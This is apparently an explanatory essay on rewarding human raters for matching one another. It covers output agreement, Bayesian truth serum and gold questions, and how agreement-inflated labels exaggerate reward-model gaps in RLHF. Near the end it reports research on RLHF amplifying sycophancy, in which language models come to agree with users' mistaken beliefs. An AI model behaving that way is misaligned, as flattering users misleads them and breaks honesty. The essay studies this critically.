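Suppose that Ben plans to be honest. When he can't tell whether he is in situation 1 or 2, the probability of a star is 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so he says "star". In situations 2 and 3, Amanda knows that the symbol is a triangle, but there is a 58% chance (0.35/0.60) that she is in situation 2, where Ben will say "star". So she says "star" there too, which means she says it in every situation. Once Ben works this out, he also says "star" every time. As a result, both say "star" even in situation 3, where they both know that the symbol is a triangle.

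If Amanda and Ben had been honest, they would have matched 65% of the time, and Amanda would always have been right. Instead, they always match and are right 40% of the time. Always saying "triangle", whatever they saw, would have been right 60% of the time. Agreement filtering would not remove any of their wrong answers. Waggoner and Chen also describe more extreme cases, in which one answer is almost always right and both players always give the other.

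Few people playing a quick game would reason like this. Amanda and Ben each have to know exactly what the other can see, and follow the consequences through several steps. The player who prefers reply B only has to guess that most people prefer A.

The type of question also matters. When players estimate an average and lose points according to the squared distance between their estimates, the same kind of reasoning leads them to the best estimate that their common knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen suggest tasks such as counting the cells in a microscope image. They prove that when players must name the most likely of several answers, output agreement can't guarantee that they report the one their common knowledge best supports.

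### From a slight bias to blind agreement

Raters' impressions vary in strength, but a preference label usually records only a choice. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this mismatch can gradually make labels worthless. The paper studies peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that pay people by comparing their answers with others' when nobody can check the answers. Output agreement is one of the simplest such rules.

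In the main example, people grade essays as high or low and earn a point for matching another grader. Each grader's impression of an essay is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all graders and one personal. Both numbers come from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The organiser asks graders to call an essay high if their impression is above 0.1.

A grader who knows only that their own impression is above 0.1 should expect another grader to say "high" 64% of the time, and one who knows only that it is below 0.1 should expect "low" 69% of the time. If graders' impressions were no more detailed than that, they would do best to report them honestly.

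But a grader whose impression is 0.11 should say "low", although the organiser's rule is to say "high". On average, half of any impression comes from the part that graders share, so the best guess about the other grader's impression is 0.055. That is below 0.1, and the chance that the other grader says "high" is about 48%.

The same reasoning applies to any threshold. If everyone else uses the threshold $\tau$, a grader with impression $x$ should say "high" only when

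$$\frac{x}{2} > \tau, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 2\tau$$

So the best response is always to double the threshold. If all the graders did this each time, the share of "high" grades would fall from 47% to 29% after three adjustments and to 1% after five. Frongillo and colleagues expect a slower change, because graders just above the threshold have the most to gain by switching to "low". In their illustration, the threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.13 and then to 0.16. As it rises, other graders are then just above it and have the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low" about every essay.

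A threshold below 0 instead falls until players report every essay as high. A threshold of exactly 0 is an unstable equilibrium, because any small departure from it grows. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that blind agreement is the only outcome one can reasonably expect in this example.

That conclusion seems too strong for real graders. The grader with an impression of 0.11 gains about four matches per hundred essays by switching, which is hard to notice without a lot of feedback. Graders would also have to notice that other people's standards had changed. Frongillo and colleagues mention that honest thresholds can be stable when impressions form separate clusters, as they might when graders judge whether a program runs or crashes. The difference between two competent replies from an AI model is often less clear, so many impressions would fall near the threshold.

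### What shuffling prevents

In a game that compares two replies, players could match without reading them by always picking the one on the left. If the designer shuffles the replies separately for each player, as in Picture This, players who follow that rule match only half the time. If 70% of players prefer one reply and 30% prefer the other, those who report their true preference match 58% of the time, so they earn the reward more often.

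Shuffling doesn't stop players from relying on a feature of the reply itself. If both always pick the longer reply, they match every time, wherever it appears on the screen. Frongillo and colleagues mention a similar problem in essay grading, where graders base the grade on the essay's first word.

Strangers are much more likely to settle on choosing by length than by the first word. A player who starts choosing by the first word gains nothing until others do the same. But many raters already like longer replies, so length helps a player predict a partner's choice from the start. Players can discover this without talking or planning, and random pairing won't stop them, because the rule works with any partner who also follows it. A designer could show only replies of equal length, but players could still coordinate on other features that many people like, such as headings and bullet points.

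Experiments on social norms suggest when this problem is most likely. In the Krupka–Weber method, researchers pay people for matching others' judgements of whether a behaviour is appropriate. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) tested the method when another answer stood out, giving people a different way to coordinate. It worked well when people had clear expectations about what was appropriate, but was more vulnerable when there was less consensus. For preference labels, that would make agreement rewards safest for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees anyway, with the risk growing as people disagree more.

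### Players who don't calculate

A reward for matching can distort answers only if players respond to it. Many may click on the reply they like, especially if they play for fun and the points are worth nothing. Matchin's players revealed some of their own tastes even though their task was to predict a stranger's. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters may have no sincere taste to hide.

The reward can still distort the labels if only some players respond to it. If half of those who prefer B report A instead, a 70–30 split in favour of A becomes 85–15. Players who still report B then match only 15% of the time, down from 30%, so they have more reason to switch.

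Players also need some idea of what other people like. Someone who has none can only go on their own taste, and should answer honestly even if they care only about points. This is one reason rewarding agreement sometimes works. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck (2026) propose asking people to rank several items and paying each person according to how many pairs they put in the same order as someone else. They prove that honest rankings give people the best chance of a high payment under a broad class of models, including the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Honest rankings also tended to earn more in a test with real data on people's sushi preferences.

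Chen and colleagues mention human feedback for language models as a possible use. Their result is a good reason not to dismiss all agreement rewards, but its conditions can't include a player who prefers B and already knows that 70% of people prefer A. That player gains by reporting A, whatever scoring rule is used for longer rankings.

Players may soon learn what most people like, because they can learn from every match or mismatch. Picture This also showed players their partner's choice after each round. A player who has seen a few hundred choices will know much better what strangers like than someone rating a first pair of replies. Experience usually makes raters more valuable, but in a matching game it also makes it easier for them to give the popular answer instead of their own.

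### Asking people about other people

Reporting the popular answer can be useful when a developer wants to know only which reply more people prefer. In that case, asking raters what other people prefer may work better than asking what they prefer themselves. The best evidence comes from elections. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) used American surveys that asked the same people whom they would vote for and who they thought would win. The surveys covered 345 state-level presidential races between 1952 and 2008, with an average of 38 respondents per race.

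The candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 80.9% of the races, while the candidate most respondents intended to vote for won in 69.3%. By Rothschild and Wolfers's count, these were different candidates in 77 races, and the one expected to win did so in 60 of them. A later comparison on the London School of Economics blog, LSE (2014), covered the last 100 days before each of the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Asking about expectations reduced error by more than half on average compared with ordinary polls, and was also more accurate than prediction markets, experts and statistical models.

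Rothschild and Wolfers explain this by pointing out that voters know how they will vote and also have some idea how their friends and family will. In the simplest version of their model, a voter's expectation is as informative as a poll of that voter and ten friends.

The same idea makes the calculation for AI replies more realistic. Suppose each rater knows their own preference and those of ten other people chosen at random, and names the reply that most of the eleven prefer. In a population split 70–30, about 92% of raters would name A, including 85% of those who prefer B. If the developer collects only one label per pair, it would identify the more popular reply 92% of the time, compared with 70% if raters gave their own preference.

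However, the labels greatly exaggerate the size of the majority. Before the 1972 election, 92.5% of respondents expected Richard Nixon to win, but only 61.8% of voters chose him. Rothschild and Wolfers corrected for this by using past results to convert expectations into vote shares. Their converted forecasts missed the actual share by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.6 for forecasts based on voting intentions.

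Developers would find this conversion harder because they have no election result to check it against. If 92% of raters name A, the true split could be 70–30. It could also be about 65–35 if each rater knows the preferences of twenty other people, or 78–22 if each knows those of only four. To find out which, developers would need to ask at least some people for their own preferences, with no reward for matching.

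Raters may also know much less about other people's taste in AI replies than voters know about an election. Friends talk about politics, but few will have discussed the particular pair of replies a rater is comparing. In another collection of polls, from several countries, Rothschild and Wolfers found that more than 180 days before an election, voters' expectations of who would win picked the winner 47.8% of the time, against 62.9% for their own voting intentions. They aren't sure why, and the polls came from only 26 elections. One possible reason is that people have little idea so early how others will vote, and a rater seeing two new replies is in the same position.

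The election surveys got useful answers about other people without paying anyone to match, and they recorded each person's own intention separately. A developer could likewise ask raters what they prefer and what they think others prefer. A game that rewards matching records only one choice, which may be the player's own preference or a guess about the partner's.

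## Can a design reward effort without punishing minority tastes?

Flat pay gives raters no reason to hide an unusual preference, but it pays someone who clicks at random as much as someone who reads both replies. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules that reward effort by comparing raters' answers, without the drawbacks of simply rewarding matches. Honesty is the best strategy under these rules if certain conditions hold, but preferences often violate those conditions. In the most thorough experiment, the rules made people less honest than flat pay did. Cruder methods, such as gold questions, look safer for minority tastes.

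### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, uses both of the questions from the election surveys. Raters say which reply they prefer, and also predict what share of raters will prefer each one. Their answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}\right)$$

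The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions, which involves multiplying them instead of adding them. Suppose people predict an 80–20 split in favour of answer A, and the actual split is 70–30. Answer B scores $\ln(0.3/0.2)$, or about 0.41, and answer A scores $\ln(0.7/0.8)$, or about −0.13. Raters also earn more for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to take the prediction question seriously.

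B scores well here because people underestimated how many would choose it, not because it is rare. If they had predicted 60% for A and 40% for B, B would have scored −0.29 and A 0.15.

When raters answer, they don't know which reply people will underestimate. But their own taste gives them a clue, because people who like B tend to think B is more popular than other people think it is. Take the earlier example of players who are as sure about the split as if they had asked ten people, seven of whom preferred A. After counting their own preference, those who like A expect 73% of people to agree with them, while those who like B expect 64% to prefer A. If there are many raters and the others are honest, their expected scores are:

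| | Answers A | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers A | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Rater prefers B | −0.11 | 0.10 |

Both raters do best by answering honestly. If the game simply rewarded matching, the rater who prefers B would do better to answer A.

The advantage disappears if raters already know how popular each reply is. If everyone knows that the split is 70–30, they all predict 70–30 and both answers score zero. Raters then neither lose nor gain by being honest, which is still an improvement on output agreement. The rule can even reward dishonesty, because a rater who suspects that others are overestimating A's popularity can expect to score higher by answering B, even if they prefer A.

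Bayesian truth serum also needs many raters. Its guarantees require the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. With three raters per pair of replies, the actual share choosing a given reply can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so luck largely determines the scores. A later version, robust Bayesian truth serum, works with small groups, but raters can get the maximum score by all giving the same answer every time.

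The rule is also hard to explain. Lehmann (2024) reviews methods of this kind and concludes that most are too complex to explain easily to participants, which makes them hard to test. Few raters would work out the table above, so they would have to trust the developer that the rule rewards honesty.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh propose a rule that needs only two raters per item and no predictions. Each rater judges several items. For an item both have judged, each rater gets one point if they agree and zero if they disagree, minus the rate of agreement expected from how often each gives each answer on other items.

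Suppose that the designer randomly numbers the replies in each pair, and that both raters see the same numbering. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of other pairs on which the two raters chose reply 1, then

$$\text{score} = (1 \text{ if they agree, otherwise } 0) - \left[f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\right]$$

Two raters who always choose reply 1 agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they score zero. Two raters who click at random agree half the time and also score zero on average. Honest raters do better, at least when there is a right answer. If each finds it 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs. Because the replies are numbered at random, each rater chooses reply 1 about half the time, so their expected agreement is 50% and they score 0.08 per pair.

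Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when everybody works hard and reports honestly, nobody can gain by changing strategy, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The designer can raise the value of a point until effort is worthwhile. If a rater would want 20 cents for the effort of reading two replies carefully, a point must be worth at least $2.50. Over 100 pairs, a careful rater would earn about 8 points on average and a random clicker about 0, but each total would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so some clickers would earn more than some careful raters by chance.

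Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that each item has a true answer and that raters who make an effort are right at least half the time. They acknowledge that honesty is harder to encourage when there may be no true answer, because some people will be in the minority even if they report truthfully.

This is a serious problem for preference labels. In the running example, 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and a rater knows this. If the other raters are honest, answering A earns an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and answering B earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The gap of 0.4 is the same as under a plain reward for matching, because the rule subtracts the same amount from both answers.

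| What both raters do | Agreement | Expected agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose reply 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Click at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report their own preference | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Choose the reply they know is more popular | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choose the longer reply | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the profit from strategies that ignore the replies altogether. It doesn't affect raters who check only which reply is longer. This strategy can't arise in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, where raters have only their own judgement of the item to go on.

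A rater with consistently unusual tastes would do badly even without knowing which replies are popular. If they agree with others on only 30% of pairs, honest answers earn −0.2 per pair, less than random clicking.

When graders' impressions vary by degree, plain output agreement gradually loses information, but Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule suffers less damage. Frongillo and colleagues find that under this rule, the outcome in which everyone gives the same grade becomes unstable, while a more informative one can be stable. In their example, graders call essays high or low. If the others use a threshold of 0.1, a grader's best response is about 0.03 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.2 under output agreement. The graders' standard therefore moves back towards the average essay rather than further from it.

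The organiser still can't choose the standard that graders apply. If a teacher wanted graders to call only excellent essays "high", they would apply an average standard instead. Robust Bayesian truth serum has the same limitation. Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting finer grades, such as low, medium and high, under a related rule and then converting them to two categories. This matters more for grading single replies than for comparing two, because the natural standard in a comparison, choosing whichever reply seems better, is already in the middle.

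### Raters who differ in consistent ways

A designer who knows that some raters have different tastes can adjust the rewards to account for this. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, group raters by how they have answered many questions. They then estimate how one group's answers relate to another's, and reward combinations of answers that occur more often on the same item than on unrelated items. In their essay-grading example, a grader who reverses good and bad grades could earn points for giving an "E" when an accurate grader gives the same essay an "A".

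This method could reward people for disagreeing if it were applied to preferences. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer the longer reply and 30% always prefer the shorter one. Members of different groups always disagree, so the rule would count disagreement between them as a success. After subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance, it would give every honest rater 0.5 per pair, whichever group they and their partner belonged to. A rater who preferred short replies but chose a long one to fit in would score −0.5 on that pair.

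Of the payment rules, this one comes closest to rewarding effort without punishing minority tastes, but the groups have to be real and visible in the data. If the 30% who prefer B are different people for every pair of replies, for different reasons each time, their past answers won't put them in a group. The method also learns the groups from what raters report, so it can't find a minority whose members already hide their preferences. And someone who pretends to like long replies on every pair will also earn 0.5, as a member of the larger group. Agarwal and colleagues promise only that no strategy pays noticeably more than honesty.

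The paper's guarantee could not have been much stronger. The paper cites a proof that no rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice for people with different tastes if it collects only their answers and the designer doesn't know how those tastes are distributed. It gets around this by using many answers from each person to estimate the distribution. On eight real datasets from crowdsourcing platforms, a small number of groups described the raters well enough to keep the error small. This is encouraging for the statistical method, but nobody in those datasets was responding to the rule.

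Agarwal and colleagues also think that with only two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler rule will probably cope with differences between raters. That is reasonable if raters differ mainly in accuracy, since their answers will still tend to agree, but not if one group likes what another dislikes.

### How people respond to these rules

The most informative experiment found that paying people by comparing their answers made them much less honest. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to play children who have visited a house on Halloween. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears, then reported to a clown which it was. The house was equally likely to be a type that gave out M&M's 20% of the time or a type that did so 70% of the time, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had received.

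In the version closest to output agreement, groups of three played 20 rounds. In each round, a player earned $1.50 for making the same claim as a randomly chosen partner and $0.10 otherwise, and their bonus was the average of these amounts. In 36% of the 104 games, all three players ended up claiming gummy bears regardless of what they had received. Fewer than 4% of games ended with everyone being honest.

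Gummy bears were only slightly more common than M&M's, at 55% of sweets. The players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. In a survey afterwards, they said they had settled on gummy bears after noticing that others were more likely to receive them. Raters who noticed that most people preferred reply A could settle on A in the same way.

Gao and colleagues also tried more complex payments. In one version, a group of four earned very little if they all made the same claim, and much more if they were all honest. This discouraged players from all making the same claim, but no game ended with everyone being honest, and only 16% of players were honest throughout. Many players seemed to be trying out strategies or answering almost at random.

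Players who got the same $0.90 per round whatever they claimed were the most honest, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that telling the truth was the easiest thing to do, and that the other payment schemes prompted people to look for a cleverer strategy.

The comparison is imperfect because the players on flat pay also played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims. The instructions made it clear that any claim was acceptable, which would have weakened the usual reluctance to lie. More importantly, players could tell which sweet they had without effort, whereas a rater has to read two replies, and some raters on flat pay won't bother. So the experiment is good evidence that these payments can teach people to misreport, but it can't show whether the extra effort the payments encourage would make up for the misreporting.

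Experiments on tasks that do need effort are more favourable. In one published in 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen offered workers many different incentives to classify a website's content. The incentives that helped most made pay depend on other workers' answers, and one of them used a description of Bayesian truth serum. The workers are unlikely to have calculated their best strategy from a description, so these incentives may have helped simply by making them think about how others would answer.

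Huang and Fu (2013), in *Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation*, compared evaluating workers against gold questions with evaluating them against each other's answers, and found that the second can produce even better results. They also found that workers did significantly better when told only that their answers would become the standard for evaluating others, even though nobody evaluated them. A developer could tell preference raters the same thing without giving them a reason to guess what other people like, though it might make them more cautious about giving an unusual answer.

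Another rule, peer truth serum, pays a larger bonus for matching on an answer that is usually rare. If the bonus is inversely proportional to how common each answer is, and raters split 70–30 between A and B, a match on B pays 2.3 times as much as a match on A. This exactly offsets B's lower chance of matching, so a rater who knows the split expects to earn the same bonus from either answer. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports that the rule corrected workers' shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%, but accuracy is only meaningful for questions that have a right answer.

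Bayesian truth serum has had some success with sensitive questions. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used it than when it didn't. Admitting to these practices is closer to revealing an unpopular taste than any of the labelling tasks are. But each psychologist already knew the answer, and the difficulty was getting them to admit it.

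Choosing and training raters may improve labels more than any of these payments. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies*, tested several ways of improving subjective judgements, using 68,000 annotations. Methods that focused on the workers, such as screening and training them, did better than those that focused on the process. For preference labels, though, training risks teaching raters what the developer likes.

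### Paying the people who rate AI replies

Recent work on language models has begun to treat raters' incentives as part of the training problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that raters mean no harm but will answer at random to save effort if no one monitors them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who care about the result, and points out that most research on the method assumes raters are honest. A rater who wants the model to give short replies, for example, might exaggerate that preference to have more influence on training.

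Exaggeration and carelessness need different remedies. Several researchers have adapted VCG, a method from auction theory in which what people pay or receive depends on how their reports affect everyone else. This discourages exaggeration, but it does not make an indifferent rater read more carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off in related work between removing the incentive to misreport and getting the best final model. For paid raters with no stake in the model, carelessness is probably the bigger problem.

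The same survey overrates output agreement by listing it alongside Bayesian truth serum as a way to elicit truthful answers to subjective questions. Output agreement gives raters who know their taste is unusual a reason to hide it.

Gold questions avoid this difficulty because a rater's pay never depends on what another rater prefers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They compared pairs of AI replies in a task that mixed two gold questions with seven ordinary ones, and earned a bonus worth half their base pay only if they got both gold questions right. For comparison, the researchers also used attention checks that told people which reply to select.

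Such an instruction is easy to spot, so a rater can look for it and click through everything else. A gold question works better if it looks like all the others. The researchers therefore chose real pairs for which a reward model predicted a more than 99.99% chance that people would prefer one reply. In the Bradley–Terry model, that requires a gap of more than 9 between the two scores, compared with 0.85 for a 70–30 split. Few people should disagree about such a pair because of taste, unless the reward model has learned a bias that makes its prediction wrong.

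Just two gold questions remove most random clickers. In the earlier case, 40 of 100 raters attentively choose A and the other 60 click at random. A random clicker has a one in four chance of passing both questions, so about 15 would remain. If A is right, about 86% of the remaining answers are correct, up from 70%, compared with 84% under agreement filtering. But if 70 raters firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, all 100 pass the gold questions and the split stays at 70–30, whereas agreement filtering would change it to 84–16.

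This design gives up two of every nine answers to gold questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that gold questions would waste too much effort at the scale needed to motivate people. That might be true if a developer had to write each one by hand, but choosing them with a reward model takes much less work. A more serious limitation is that easy questions reward only the attention needed to answer them. Someone who reads just the first line of each reply might pass every time and still miss a bug further down.

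A developer could also pay raters for agreeing with themselves. Some pairs would appear twice, days apart and in a different order. Raters would gain 0.5 points for repeating their choice and lose 0.5 for changing it, so random clicking would average zero. Someone with a firm preference would earn 0.5 per repeated pair, whichever option they preferred and whether or not they knew which was more popular. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated 68% of their choices after three days, would average about 0.18.

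Self-consistency would be a risky basis for large bonuses, though. A rater who always chose the longer reply would be perfectly consistent while reading very little. Raters might also repeat an earlier answer they no longer believed. It would be safer to use repeated pairs to measure the labels' reliability, and to base pay mostly on gold questions where the longer reply isn't always the right answer.

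### Letting raters talk

Raters can also cooperate by discussing the replies, with no reward for agreeing. *Working in Pairs* (2018) tested communication between Mechanical Turk workers on the common tasks of labelling images, reading text from images and transcribing audio. Workers who communicated with a peer did significantly better than those who worked alone. This is stronger evidence than the similar result from Gwario, because in this study the researchers decided who could talk.

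All three tasks have answers that one person can point out to another. Some disagreements about AI replies are like this. If one rater notices that the code in reply B doesn't run, they can tell the other, who can check it. Discussion could correct a mistake that most raters make, which voting can't do.

Other disagreements come from an ambiguous request, like the earlier one about a PostgreSQL server. The raters can't find out what the user meant by talking to each other, but their discussion will show the developer that the prompt has two reasonable readings. If the raters simply prefer different styles of poem, they have nothing to resolve, and any agreement they reach will come from persuasion, politeness or a wish to finish.

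Forcing a group to agree would be especially harmful in that last case. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, that raters discuss each pair of replies in groups of five, and that every group adopts its majority's view. About 84% of the groups would choose A. If the developer recorded one label per group, the share for B would fall from 30% to 16%, as it does with agreement filtering, but the developer would have no record of the raters who were outvoted.

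Discussion is also slow and awkward to organise, because it takes the time of at least two people who are available at once. When Gao and colleagues first ran their sweets experiment, workers accepted the task at different times and waited so long for a game to start that some stopped paying attention or disconnected. The researchers had to recruit people in advance and invite them by email. Raters could instead exchange written comments without being online together, though they would lose the chance to ask each other questions.

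A developer can limit the damage to minority tastes by collecting a private answer from each rater before and after the discussion, and by paying raters the same whether or not they change their minds. The second answers are better if most raters who chose B switch after hearing about a bug in it, but the first are better if they switch after hearing only that everyone else likes A.

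## What happens to a reward model trained on labels that were rewarded for matching?

Agreement rewards and agreement filtering make a majority look larger than it is. A reward model trained on such labels scores the popular reply too far above the other, at least if the minority sincerely preferred the other. This does no harm if a developer only needs to know which of two replies more people prefer, but it can matter a good deal if the developer trains a language model on the scores.

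### How far the scores move

When 70% of sincere labels favour A and 30% favour B, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by about 0.85. If the developer keeps only the answers on which two raters matched, 49 of every 100 pairs of raters remain for A and 9 for B, so

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.49}{0.09} = 2\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.69$$

Filtering squares the odds and therefore doubles the gap, whatever the original split. The reward model now predicts that 84% of people prefer A.

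An agreement reward can move the scores further, because it changes what people report. If half of those who prefer B report A, the labels split 85–15 and the gap is about 1.73. Filtering those labels would double the gap again, to 3.47. If everyone reports A, the labels put no limit on the gap, which can keep growing as long as training continues. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift towards certainty as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models.

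Developers can stop the drift with regularisation, which here means a penalty for extreme scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a penalty that grows with the square of each score. With that formula, unanimous labels give a gap of about 3.9 at a penalty weight of 0.01 and about 5.8 at a weight of 0.001. So once everyone reports A, the gap depends on the developer's settings and no longer on how many people prefer A. The penalty hardly affects sincere labels, whose gap falls from 0.85 to 0.83 at the larger weight.

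Whether a wider gap is an improvement depends on why 30% of people chose B. If A is right and the 30% made mistakes, a perfect rater would never choose B, so predicting 84% for A is better than predicting 70%. If the 30% hold a minority taste, the 70% prediction was already correct, and filtering has hidden about half of the support for B.

### When the size of the gap matters

Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard formula for the ideal result. For two replies, it comes to

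$$\text{odds of A after training} = \text{odds of A before} \times e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often, it ends up giving B this often:

| Labels | Gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.85 | 30% | 16% | 1.4% |
| Matched answers only | 1.69 | 16% | 3% | 0.02% |
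| Everyone reports A, penalty weight 0.01 | 3.9 | 2% | 0.04% | Almost never |

Doubling the gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. In this simple case, a developer could undo the filter's effect by optimising half as hard, or get its benefits from the full set of labels by optimising twice as hard. An agreement reward is harder to undo because it affects some pairs of replies more than others, depending on how well players know which reply is popular.

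The size of the gap doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the model writes four replies and each is equally likely to be A or B, the user gets A about 94% of the time, whether A's score is higher by 0.85 or 1.69.

Sincere labels therefore don't protect a minority taste by themselves. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without a penalty for moving away from its starting point, a language model will give the majority's choice every time, even if the preference is only 51% to 49%. The usual penalty adds a different bias, towards whatever the model already preferred. If the model already chose A 79% of the time, training it on a reward that accurately reflected a 70–30 preference for A, with the penalty's weight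 $\beta$ set to 1, would raise that to 90%.

Xiao and colleagues replace this restraint with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model gives A and B in the proportions the reward model predicts. In tests on two language models, their method reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 in one and from 1.16 to 0.68 in the other. An agreement reward is riskiest for a developer who uses this method, because any exaggeration in the labels carries directly into the model's replies.

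### When the majority's favourite is a poor choice

Labels also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, and a reply that mentions the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 70% of the students who rate replies are well off and find the reply without the grant 1 point more useful, while 30% need the money and find the reply with it 10 points more useful. Mentioning the grant is better on average by

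$$0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 1 = 2.3$$

points, but a reward model trained on sincere labels puts the other reply ahead by 0.85. Filtering would double that lead. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. They also warn against simply favouring whoever feels most strongly, which could be dangerous.

With more than two replies, filtering can change which reply ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters differ in ways the reward model's training data doesn't record, the model ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other replies, if raters compare every pair equally often.

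Suppose reply A is a joke that 70% of people find funny and 30% find offensive. Replies B, C and D are plain answers, listed from best to worst. The 70% rank the replies A, B, C, D, and the 30% rank them B, C, D, A.

| Reply | Borda count, sincere labels | Matched answers only | Everyone reports the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| B | 77% | 72% | 67% |
| C | 43% | 39% | 33% |
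| D | 10% | 5% | 0% |

With sincere labels, B gets the highest score. It loses to A by 70–30, but everyone ranks it first or second, while 30% of people rank A last. With matched answers, A gets the highest score because the answers understate how many people prefer a plain answer to the joke, though they still record that B beats C and D every time. This reversal depends on a particular pattern of tastes, and in many cases the same reply would win either way.

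### Random errors and shared ones

Random errors narrow the reward gap, the opposite of what an agreement reward does. Reversing 30% of labels at random turns a 70–30 split into 58–42, which cuts the gap from 0.85 to 0.32 but leaves A ahead. This explains why reward models can tolerate so many errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, though the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reported that a reward model with 25% random label noise still scored 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on the harder RM-Bench, close to its results with clean labels.

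The language models themselves can be more sensitive to wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained models on simulated labels and counted how often replies written after training beat those written before. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. They found that the type of error did not matter, but none of the three types they tested systematically favoured one kind of reply, such as the longer one.

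It can also matter which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 30% of labels, choosing the pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, while choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller of two reward models, reversing the closest pairs changed which reply scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, since one of the three simulated types also made most of its errors on close pairs. A possible explanation is that those errors made the labels on close pairs random, while Wu reversed every one of them and so trained the model consistently in the wrong direction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that real disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, so experiments with purely random errors may underestimate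 the harm.

A bias that many raters share is more dangerous because collecting more labels doesn't average it out. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. If raters favour agreeable replies, the reward model learns to score them higher, and training then makes them more common. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeable replies higher, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up. The effect is strongest where the model was undecided before training. If agreeable replies score 1.69 higher and $\beta = 1$, a model that was sycophantic half the time before training would be sycophantic 84% of the time afterwards, while one that started at 1% would reach only about 5%.

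Rewarding players for agreeing could produce this kind of bias, for example by leading them to choose the longer reply, and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal it. A reward model that always picks the popular reply agrees with 70% of sincere labels but 84% of matched ones. A developer who switched from testing on sincere labels to testing on matched ones would therefore see accuracy rise by 14 points even though the model hadn't changed.

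### Reward models that represent disagreement

Keeping every sincere label helps, but a reward model can still fail to learn where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on all the individual answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. A model would learn the gap of 0.85 if it had plenty of labels for a single pair of replies. For new replies, it has to predict from the text how raters would split, and these models did so badly.

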